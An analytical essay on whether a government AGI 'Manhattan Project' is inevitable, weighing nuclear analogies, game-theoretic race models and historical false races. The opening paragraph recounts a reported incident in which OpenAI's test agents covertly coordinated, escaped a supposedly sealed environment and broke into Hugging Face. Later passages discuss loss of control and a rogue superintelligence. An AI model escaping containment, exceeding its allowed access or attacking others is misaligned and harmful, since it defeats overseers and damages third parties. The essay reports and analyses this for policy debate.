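By 2026 AI agents needed much less help than the chatbots that Tabarrok and Aschenbrenner were arguing about. In War on the Rocks, the nuclear-policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons recounts the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents in what it took to be a sealed environment, on a task that the task's designers believed was impossible. The agents set up an unauthorized message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and divided into teams. When they concluded that they could not succeed from inside, they exploited a weakness to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the information they needed.

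Tabarrok expected the buyer to provide the organization, the tools and the knowledge of the situation. In this case the agents organized themselves and looked for the knowledge they lacked. An army that wanted to break into a foreign network might have very little to add in secret, and the commercial model would be most of the weapon.

One incident cannot settle the matter, and OpenAI contributed a good deal to this one by supplying the computing power, the goal and the software through which the agents first contacted one another. Hugging Face was also probably an easier target than a military command system. Agents that can write cyberattacks don't remove the need to physically build bombers, ships and missiles, so for those weapons the sequence of open inputs and secret final steps looks much as it did before. The electricity comparison has become weakest for cyberattacks and AI research,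 where the work is done entirely on computers. These are two of the activities on which Aschenbrenner's forecast depends most.

The companies themselves have begun to hold back their most capable models. Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users, who could use it to fix weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. Neither decision put the government in charge of the companies, but a firm that sells its strongest model only to approved buyers is more like a maker of stealth fighters than an electricity company.

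Electricity companies do not ask the Air Force how it will use their power, but Anthropic set limits on the Pentagon's use of its models for surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. It lost its contract, and the Defense Department then designated it a "supply chain risk", which courts have held to be unlawful, according to War on the Rocks. The episode gave officials a reason to want more control, which weakens the case that they will be content to remain customers. But they might not need more control, because they can buy competing models from other companies. Switching suppliers would not solve the problem if one company got far ahead of the rest.

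### What the comparison with nuclear weapons is good for

Tabarrok calls nuclear weapons an outlier in passing, but Hatz reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The scholars justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and could do harm on a global scale. They also list many differences. AI is mostly software, it changes very fast, private companies lead its development, and the world has not agreed on how dangerous it is. Most of them think the contest over AI as a whole should not be called an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, whereas a nuclear warhead has only one use.

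Critics often conclude that such differences make the comparison useless for policy, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* does. Hatz disagrees because the scholars in the review mostly use nuclear history in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts from deterrence theory, study the failures of early attempts at international control, and use proposals from the 1940s to show that governments have seriously considered radical ideas before.

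This defense does not justify the forecast. A scholar can learn from the failure of a nuclear treaty without believing that AI is like plutonium. But predicting a state program for AGI because there was one for the bomb only makes sense if the two cases are alike in whatever made the government take charge. They differ in this respect, because no company was already building a bomb.

The review also contains an argument against centralization that Tabarrok did not use. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its isolation and guards. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, an AI project's key ideas would leak at about the same rate, and rival teams would stay close behind. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's Project might accept all the drawbacks of secrecy and still fail to keep its ideas secret. Modern spies, though, would be after the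 file containing the trained model, whereas those at Los Alamos had to carry out descriptions of a bomb. Strict physical security might protect that file better than it protects ideas, which researchers carry in their heads.

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison is most useful as a warning about power in the hands of one person. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the heads of the leading AI companies decide when to release models that others could use to cause harm on a huge scale. Like Aschenbrenner, she points out that the president faces checks that the executives, who answer mainly to investors, do not. But she concludes that the government should write rules that bind every company, whereas he concluded that it should run the work itself. Nuclear history doesn't favor either conclusion, because the United States built its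 bombs in a state program but licensed private reactors.

Gibbons also compares the way AI companies work with what the Pentagon calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control at all times. Armed forces guard every warhead, whereas AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. Her comparison exposes a gap in Tabarrok's argument. He asks only whether open production would give away military secrets, which is nearly the whole question for steel and electricity. But a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if no army had modified it. Governments guard plutonium before anyone has made it into a bomb, and they might want to guard such a model for the same reason. Gibbons proposes stricter test environments, delayed releases and firm limits on AI that improves itself. These measures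 go well beyond what a customer can demand, but none requires a state program.

Rehman thinks the comparison fails because a government would struggle to know when the decisive moment had come. After the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, British and American weather planes collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington doubted that the American monopoly was over until they saw further evidence. There is no comparable way to detect superintelligence, which strengthens Panda's doubt that AI will ever have a "Hiroshima moment". A government waiting for proof would probably keep buying AI while debating how capable it was. Even the agents' escapes in 2026 may not change that. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of an essay on the nuclear comparison, reports the view that such incidents are too remote from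 most people's lives to create lasting political pressure on their own.

### Between customer and commander

The companies' head start also makes a state program harder to begin. Daniel Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, concluded in 2024 that the government had already lost its chance of a monopoly. Investors have since become another obstacle. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, repeats a colleague's remark that canceling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A president who wanted to merge the AI companies would have to consider how the markets would react, which is a strong incentive to leave the companies alone.

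Rehman is more doubtful that laboratories developing technology of such military importance can go on operating like ordinary technology companies. Like Aschenbrenner, he worries about spies, and he adds that foreign agents could sabotage the companies or threaten their staff. He mentions one proposal under which the state would leave low-risk models largely unregulated and require something close to military security for the most dangerous. He also describes an exchange that Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have suggested, in which the companies would give the government earlier access to their models and a closer view of their work. In return, they would receive computing resources, intelligence about foreign threats, and the use of federal land with enough power for large data centers.

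The Department of Energy already works in a similar way. It inherited the Manhattan Project's reliance on contractors, and outside organizations still operate its 17 national laboratories. Poneman counted over 95,000 contract workers there under some 14,000 federal officials. At the Idaho National Laboratory, government scientists help several companies competing fiercely to design new reactors, and they keep each company's information from the others. Poneman sees a large role for the department, which may reflect his time as its deputy secretary from 2009 to 2014. But the arrangement has handled nuclear secrets for decades without requiring rivals to merge.

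The federal government might host several companies' most sensitive AI work on guarded sites, with cleared staff and government power plants. The companies would still choose their own research plans and compete for customers, so this would not be a state program. But the government would be more than a customer, because it could cut off a defiant company's access to the sites or its electricity.

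## The case that calling the program inevitable helps to bring it about

Aschenbrenner and Tabarrok make opposite forecasts, but both write as if forecasts had no effect on what governments do. A government may, however, start an AI program partly because its officials have read that such a program is coming, or that a rival's is. Some critics of the AI race therefore worry less about whether the program is inevitable than about how people behave once they believe it is.

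### A false belief that comes true

The sociologist Robert Merton named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined it as starting with "a false definition of the situation", which leads people to act in a new way that makes the false belief come true. In his example, set in 1932, a rumor spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, and depositors line up to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the rumor comes true within a couple of days. Merton invented this bank, according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), but he meant it to explain the failure of hundreds of real ones. He contrasted the bank run with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

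Merton also gave an example much closer to AI, in which people in two countries believe that war between them is "inevitable". Their representatives grow apart, and each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones of its own. Stockpiles grow on both sides until the expectation of war has helped to cause one.

Merton's definition requires the prediction to be false at first. If the military stakes would have produced a state program anyway, Aschenbrenner's forecast was correct but not self-fulfilling, however many officials read it. Anyone who calls it self-fulfilling needs evidence that the program would not have come, or would have come much later, if nobody had predicted it. Calling it self-fulfilling also contradicts the strongest meaning of "inevitable", because a program that no choice can prevent would come whether or not anyone believed in it.

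The outcome alone cannot show whether the prediction helped bring it about. Merton warned that the prophet will point to the course of events as proof that he was right all along. If Washington started a program in 2028, Aschenbrenner could say he had foreseen it, and his critics could say he had helped cause it. A historian would have to find out why officials acted, for example whether they had intelligence about an actual Chinese program or only believed there must be one.

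### When expectations can start a race

Forecasts can cause a race only if each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. We can use game theory to state this condition exactly. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. For the United States, mutual restraint has value R, racing alone T, holding back alone S, and a race between both P. The table gives illustrative values, where higher is better.

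| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | R = 10 | S = 0 |
| United States races | T = 2 | P = 1 |

Let p be the chance, in the eyes of American officials, that China will restrain. Restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. When R is greater than T and P is greater than S, restraint is at least as good as racing if

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

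With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 1/(8 + 1) = 1/9, or about 11 percent. American officials should hold back if they think China is at least that likely to hold back too.

Now suppose they put that chance at 30 percent. Restraint is worth 3 to them and racing is worth 1.3, so they hold back. Then several years of confident forecasts persuade them that China is almost certain to race, and their estimate falls to 5 percent. Restraint is now worth 0.5 and racing 1.05, so they start a program, although nothing has changed in China or in the technology. Chinese officials see the program, conclude that the United States will not hold back, and race as well. The forecasts come true only because people believed them, and both countries end up with 1 when each could have had 10.

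With these numbers, the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back and racing otherwise. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is better than mutual restraint, so T is greater than R. If T were 12 in the table, the United States would gain by racing whether or not China held back, so no value of p would make restraint worthwhile. Officials who understood this would race whatever anyone predicted about China, and talk of inevitability would be harmless because it would be true. The objection to such talk therefore depends on which of the two games the countries are playing.

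### Why the race might be a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Like advocates of racing, they assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that on these assumptions a country would be in grave danger even if it raced alone.

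Rivals might go to war to stop the program, and its developers might lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the assumption of a decisive advantage makes it both more likely and more serious. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or interfere, so a decisive lead requires a very sudden jump in ability, which leaves engineers the least time to work out new methods of control. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers would also be a mortal threat to its own country if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman also fear whoever commands the system at home, because an advantage over every foreign army is also an advantage over Congress and the courts. A country that fears all this would rather that nobody built superintelligence than build it alone, so R is greater than T.

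The payoffs above come from their paper, with one correction. Their printed table gives 2 to a country that restrains while the other races, and 0 to the country that races. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, this would make restraint the best choice whatever the other side did. That would remove the dilemma and contradict their statement that if one player defects, the other does better to defect too. They evidently swapped the two numbers, so the payoffs above give 2 to the lone racer and 0 to the lone restrainer, which matches their description.

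Katzke and Futerman's argument is effective against Aschenbrenner because he grants the premise about decisive advantage. It is weaker against officials who think that American engineers would keep control and that a president could safely hold the power. Such officials would put T above R, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma for them. A government that wanted to dominate the world rather than just survive would probably do the same. The argument depends on both governments being afraid of winning, because one that isn't can spoil restraint. If Beijing would race whatever Washington did, American officials who knew this would set p at zero and race too, even if they would have preferred mutual restraint.

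They also make the danger look easier to escape than it is. They say that the critical probability falls as the gap widens between the value of mutual restraint and the value of a mutual race, and conclude that countries' inspections of each other's work could be far from perfect. But that gap does not appear in the formula. If racing alone were worth 9.5 instead of 2, the gap would still be 9, but the critical probability would rise from 1/9 to 2/3. It depends on how much a country would lose by racing against a rival who holds back, compared with how much it would lose by holding back against a rival who races.

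### The example of 10 and 20 percent

Another example in their paper shows how fragile restraint could be. In this example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of it. If it does not build, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage, and American officials regard these as equally disastrous. Building halves the risk of disaster, so a government that cares about its survival builds.

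Katzke and Futerman use the example to show that such a government might knowingly risk human extinction. The example also shows what could change the choice. Restraint would be safer if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of a Chinese program from 20 to 5 percent, or if anything else brought it below 10 percent. Restraint would also be safer if building were sufficiently more dangerous than the example allows. A separate 12 percent chance that an American project would provoke a ruinous war or lead to a coup would raise the total risk of building to about 21 percent, just above the 20 percent risk of restraint.

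If survival is worth 1 and disaster 0, the example is also a trust dilemma, because the United States would do better to hold back if it were certain that China would. But here restraint is the better choice only if officials are at least 90 percent sure that China will hold back, compared with 11 percent in the payoff table. Both figures come from illustrations in the same paper. They differ so much because the table makes a mutual race almost as bad as being left behind, while the example assumes that a country that builds gets there first and faces only the 10 percent risk.

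The threshold affects how much harm a forecast can do. If it is 11 percent, forecasters would have to convince officials that Chinese restraint was very unlikely. If it is 90 percent, they would only have to raise the estimated chance of a Chinese program from 5 percent to 15, which an intelligence briefing or a widely read essay could plausibly do. So the worry about self-fulfilling forecasts is most serious if officials think that superintelligence is fairly safe to build and that losing the race to build it would be terrible, which is roughly how people who favor a race describe it.

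Words can also raise p. Katzke and Futerman mention that a leader could publicly promise to cooperate and would lose credibility by breaking the promise. They consider this a weak device and doubt that any realistic promise could bind a state that thought its survival was at stake. That seems right, and it also means that careless talk can do damage more easily than reassuring talk can repair it. An official who hears that a rival is racing can protect himself by racing, but one who hears that the rival has stopped has to take a risk to stop too.

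### How belief in a race lowers care

A false belief in a race could do harm even if no government started a program. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects the precautions developers take.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success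 as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, since it gets s on average if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival does. The cost is the same tiny amount divided by n, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins, and it wins one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

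s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. Suppose there are two teams with maximum enmity, and µ is 1, so that dropping every precaution is worth as much as the largest possible difference in talent. Each team then chooses a safety level of one half, and there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero.

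Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when µ is 2, which means that capability matters more than cutting corners.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
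| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when teams don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

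They did not consider mistaken beliefs, but their formula extends easily to one. A developer with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, so it takes every precaution. If it wrongly comes to believe that it has one equally matched and hated rival, then with µ at 1 it will cut its safety to one half, creating a real 50 percent chance of disaster. Talk of a race can also raise e, the level of enmity. In the example of 10 and 20 percent, American officials consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control of the technology, which makes e exactly 1. Writers who say that the free world will not survive a Chinese lead are urging their readers to adopt that value.

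The model is too simple to predict how a real laboratory would behave. In the model, safety does nothing except slow a team down. A reader objected in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, that a system may need some kinds of safety to work at all, since nobody can use an AI that ignores instructions. Teams in the model also cannot agree to wait or choose not to compete. Real companies have more freedom, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI held back their most capable models during fierce competition.

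Some of the results are awkward for critics of a state program. If having fewer teams is safer, that is an argument for merging the laboratories, as Aschenbrenner proposes, although a merger that provoked a Chinese program would leave two hostile teams. The finding about information also seems to count against inspections, which would show each side how far the other had got. Inspections would be risky if they revealed a close contest, but an inspector who confirmed that the other side had no superintelligence project would reduce the number of competitors, which makes the race safer in the model.

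### What people have used the race story for

Concern about the language of racing is older than ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the story of a race as a risk distinct from an actual race, and named cutting corners as a possible consequence. They also acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real events, such as companies' competition for researchers and China's announcement of ambitious goals. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that the "arms race" narrative was wrong to present falling behind as the greatest danger of AI, and that the narrative created significant new dangers.

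These early works explained how the story could do harm. The fullest account of how people have used it is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The article follows the story from 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

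Many others made the same kind of pitch. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned about China's progress and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In January 2025 the head of Scale AI, a company with a $249 million defense contract, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to "win the AI war". OpenAI's advice on the administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data.

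Much of this campaigning was for less government involvement. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test the safety of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argued that treating American primacy as a matter of national security lets the administration oppose any slowdown as dangerous.

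The predictions that a race with China is inevitable and that a state program is inevitable may have opposite effects on policy, though people who fear self-fulfilling forecasts often treat them as one. So far the story of a race has mostly helped companies avoid rules and win contracts, which makes a race between companies more likely but does little to put a government in charge of them. Even the $1.8 billion is less than 2 percent of the roughly $120 billion a year that a program would cost if it took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project. The story could still lead to a state program indirectly, if rules that companies had blocked turned out to be necessary and a frightened government then intervened suddenly.

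The article is good evidence of who told the story and who profited from it, but weaker evidence that the story changed what governments did. It connects the Schmidt commission and a small group of researchers, foundations and officials to the October 2022 export controls through shared ideas and staff. But some of those officials might have wanted to restrict China's access to chips anyway, because China's 2017 plan was real and public. Amid the same talk of a race, the Trump administration at one point favored exporting American chips widely. Belief in a race does not determine policy by itself if it can support both blocking and selling chips.

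The best evidence of the mechanism Merton described is a remark at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The American AI plan had just come out, and its first line said that the United States was in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. In the game's terms, a sentence written for Americans had lowered the Chinese estimate of American restraint. This is one person's remark, and the Chinese government has not said that its policy changed as a result.

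Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race toward decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", arguing that it is inaccurate and might be self-fulfilling. The first claim is about China's actual plans and needs its own evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects instead that treating superintelligence as destiny makes it seem more urgent than democratic government, environmental limits or the accountability of companies. This objection could hold even if the forecast were correct, since a country can neglect its other problems while it prepares for superintelligence.

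### From forecast to advice

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner bases his advice to officials on his forecast: "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better." He argues that the government would need a couple of years to secure the laboratories, brief the important officials and build a working merged laboratory. If it stepped in only at the end, he says, there would be chaos, and spies would already have taken the secrets and the model weights.

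The advice to start early is sensible if "inevitable" is literally true. Suppose an official rates having no project at 8, a well-prepared early project at 5, and a late, chaotic project at 2. If she is certain that a project will come, she can only choose between early and late, and she should start now. But if she thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that a late project will follow if she waits, waiting is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8, or 5.6. That is more than the 5 she gives an early project, so she should wait. She should start early only if she puts the chance above 50 percent.

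Most people would call a 90 percent chance of a project "nearly inevitable", and at 90 percent she should start. But her estimate comes partly from forecasts like Aschenbrenner's. If he persuades her to raise it from 40 to 60 percent, she starts the project, and the chance of a project rises to 100 percent.

An official who thinks that having no project would be the worst outcome would start one early, however likely it was to happen anyway. Aschenbrenner holds this view because he thinks private companies cannot be trusted with superintelligence and would lose it to spies, so calling a project inevitable adds nothing to his case for starting early. The claim matters only to people who would prefer no project, and it persuades them by implying that their preferred outcome is impossible.

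His advice also leaves out how China would respond. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party will probably have noticed what is happening and launched a formidable effort of its own, but he does not consider in the chapter whether an early American project might be what made it notice. His plan to share the peaceful benefits abroad does include a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against the countries that accept it. In the game, if China believed the promise, this would raise S, the value of holding back while the other side races, and China would have less reason to race. But China would have little reason to believe a government that expected to be too strong for anyone to hold it to its word.

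### Whether governments act on forecasts

The simplest reply is that governments respond to what their rivals can do, not to essays, and have intelligence agencies to check what they read. The official who heard Altman's claim in 2017 apparently doubted it, unlike Merton's depositors, who believed the rumor. Aschenbrenner's essay has not brought about the program it predicted either. Dubach records that by May 2026 the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and export controls had loosened, although some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2028 or later.

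A passing panic can cause a bank to fail, but it will not produce a state program. Depositors can withdraw their savings in an hour, at no cost, and every withdrawal brings the bank closer to failure, whereas a state program needs budgets, laws and the cooperation of rich companies.

These are good reasons to think that no single essay could cause a program. They are less convincing about beliefs that a whole government comes to share over ten years. Intelligence agencies can count missiles, but they can't directly observe an intention to build superintelligence, because a large data center looks much the same whether its owner is training a commercial chatbot or something more ambitious. Officials will have to interpret this ambiguous evidence using the ideas they already have. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding warns that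 leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race "will react accordingly", and that because nobody knows where the finish line is, their only rule will be never to slow down or help anyone else.

A more serious version of the reply is that incentives drive the race. According to Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, both Washington and Beijing understand that AGI is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Whoever builds AGI first would have an enormous advantage, so each has an incentive to launch an unfinished system. On this view, the race would continue even if everyone stopped talking about it.

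But fear that the other side will get there first rests on a prediction of what the other side will do. Suppose, as in an illustration from the same article, that the product has a 50 percent chance of blowing up. On the assumptions of the 10 and 20 percent example, even a government that wanted above all to avoid defeat would do better to hold back unless it thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to build. The incentives make racing reasonable for a government that expects its rival to build, but they do not show that the expectation is correct. The article's conclusion follows only if each side would race even when sure that the other would not, which is hard to reconcile with both understanding the danger.

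### Warnings that prepare and warnings that deter

Even if forecasts can cause races, forecasters should not keep quiet. A government that has heard nothing about superintelligence will be unprepared if it arrives, and Aschenbrenner is probably right that officials who start in a panic will do worse than officials who have had time to think. The New Atlantis makes the same point in its discussion of his essay, with the maxim "forewarned is forearmed". It grants that he may well be wrong, but argues that an unlikely danger can still be worth preparing for.

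Forecasters can warn people without calling anything inevitable. They can say how likely they think a state program is, what would make it less likely, and which preparations, such as protecting model weights, would be useful whether or not one is created. Telling a president that the chance is, for example, 60 percent and that an agreement with China would cut it to 30 is more informative than calling the program inevitable, and it leaves the president with a decision to make.

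Telling people that a belief is false may not be enough to end a race it has started. Merton thought a self-fulfilling prophecy ends only when people abandon the belief behind it, but he doubted that education could make them do so. In his main example, white members of American trade unions excluded Black workers as strikebreakers, which left many of them with no work except strikebreaking. Lectures on prejudice did not change this, but strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted them. If the comparison holds, articles that call the AI race a fiction will do less to end it than an arrangement that lets each government see that the other is holding back.

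An alarming forecast can also prevent what it predicts, because people who hear it may change their behavior. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. Barnett and Scher hope for something like this when they predict a national project in order to argue for a halt.

Whether a forecast encourages racing or restraint depends on what it leads people to fear. In the example of 10 and 20 percent, officials build because they fear China more than they fear losing control. If a forecaster convinces them that the chance of losing control is 25 percent, restraint becomes the safer choice, although their opinion of China has not changed. If the forecaster also convinces them that China is 40 percent likely to build, building becomes the safer choice again.

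Aschenbrenner's essay warns both that the project might produce a rogue superintelligence that tries to seize control from its overseers and that China will steal or match American work unless the government acts. The commission that advised Congress later in 2024 recommended a program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Its members may have reached that view independently of the essay, but their recommendation addresses only the warning about China.

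## Whether there is a rival program to race against

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on China being a serious rival to the United States, one that is already trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. Officials can start a race because they wrongly believe a rival is racing, and twice in the last century Americans sped up the development of a weapon because of such a mistake.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

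*Are you really in a race?* (Haydn Belfield, 2022) follows two people who joined those efforts, the physicist Leo Szilard and the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg. It draws mostly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*.

Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, had good reason to fear a German bomb. German chemists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and the scientists who had fled Hitler saw no reason Germany would lose its lead. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full program. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and German arms factories needed the materials and workers. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. When Roosevelt gave the American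 program his final approval that December, Germany had been out of the race for six months and was doing only modest research on reactors.

The Allies were sure only in late 1944 that there was no German program to deter. That autumn the physicist Joseph Rotblat heard this from a British colleague and resigned from the Manhattan Project. According to Ellsberg, he was the only scientist who did, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling the others why. Secrecy cannot fully explain why the others stayed, because Rotblat's 1985 memoir shows that the same information was available to everyone at Los Alamos, as a reader of Belfield's essay pointed out. Rotblat recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place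 two months later.

Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. It is more worrying that the program continued so easily after the reason for it was gone. An American president who started an AGI program out of fear of China might find it just as hard to stop after learning that China had no such program.

The second mistake began with Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. A month later the Gaither Report, written by an official committee, warned President Eisenhower that the Soviets were pulling ahead in missiles. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected them to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. A force of several hundred could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute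 that advised the Air Force, was so sure of the danger that he did not join its generous pension plan.

According to Daniel Ellsberg, new intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. A since-declassified US government estimate from September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, still far short of several hundred. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The United States kept building its own missiles anyway.

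Germany had no bomb program because it could not spare the resources. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile before the United States did and could have built many more missiles, but chose not to. American analysts had a fair idea of what Soviet industry could produce and mistook it for what Soviet leaders had decided to produce. People who study China could easily make the same mistake, because China has plenty of engineers, money and electricity, and a government that can mobilize them.

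Belfield thinks the two American efforts brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the stockpiling of long-range missiles by about five years. Nobody can check these figures, but the missile figure is easier to believe because it is based on when the Soviets actually began their buildup.

### The race that was real

The Soviet atomic bomb is the obvious counterexample. American analysts thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build one, but it tested its first in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Belfield attributes this speed to Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project. Stalin had approved only a small effort during the war, but ordered a crash program after Hiroshima.

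The Manhattan Project did eventually have a rival in the Soviet Union, an ally at the time, and the Americans' own success helped to create the Soviet program. This complicates both sides of the argument about AGI. Those who think China has no crash program today may be right, but China could still start one after an American company demonstrates AGI. An American program meant to stay ahead of China might give China both a reason to start its own and files to steal for it.

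One reader objected that Belfield had based his lessons on two cases that suited his argument. Belfield agreed that his essay could not show whether governments more often imagine races or miss them, and said he had meant it as a cautionary tale. He also mentions that in the 1970s Moscow wrongly assumed the United States was cheating on the treaty banning biological weapons, and secretly built the largest germ-weapons program in history. President Nixon had already closed the American program. Chinese officials could misjudge an American AI program in the same way.

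### What China's official plans aim at

In 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan's goal is for China to lead an industry, and the government has set similar goals for electric cars and solar panels.

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators usually render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. A month later, the city of Beijing issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* that dealt mostly with computing power, data and the training of large models. Both texts can be cited as evidence of official Chinese interest in AGI, but the officials may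 have had something like GPT-4 in mind.

Xi Jinping's remarks to a Politburo study session in April 2025 offer evidence both for and against the view that China is racing to build superintelligence. He called for using the country's "new whole-nation system", an updated version of the state mobilization that produced China's atomic bomb. He also said the work should be oriented toward applications, which would be an odd instruction if the goal were to build superintelligence first.

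The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets concern how widely people use AI, whereas a Manhattan-style program would focus on how capable the best system was. The plan is consistent with Jeffrey Ding's view that absorbing a technology matters more than inventing it first.

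The national AI fund that China set up in January 2025 is also far smaller than a Manhattan Project-style program would need. It has about 60 billion yuan, or a little over $8 billion, to invest over several years. A program that took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost China well over 500 billion yuan in a single year. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has promised to spend 380 billion yuan of its own on AI and cloud computing over three years, which is about twice the fund's total each year.

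The fund is only part of state spending. Local governments also subsidize data centers, and state-owned telephone companies build them. A secret program would not appear in published budgets, just as the Manhattan Project was hidden from most members of Congress in 1944. The public figures are good evidence that the open policy is about industry, but weak evidence about anything Beijing is trying to hide.

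### How far the state directs the companies

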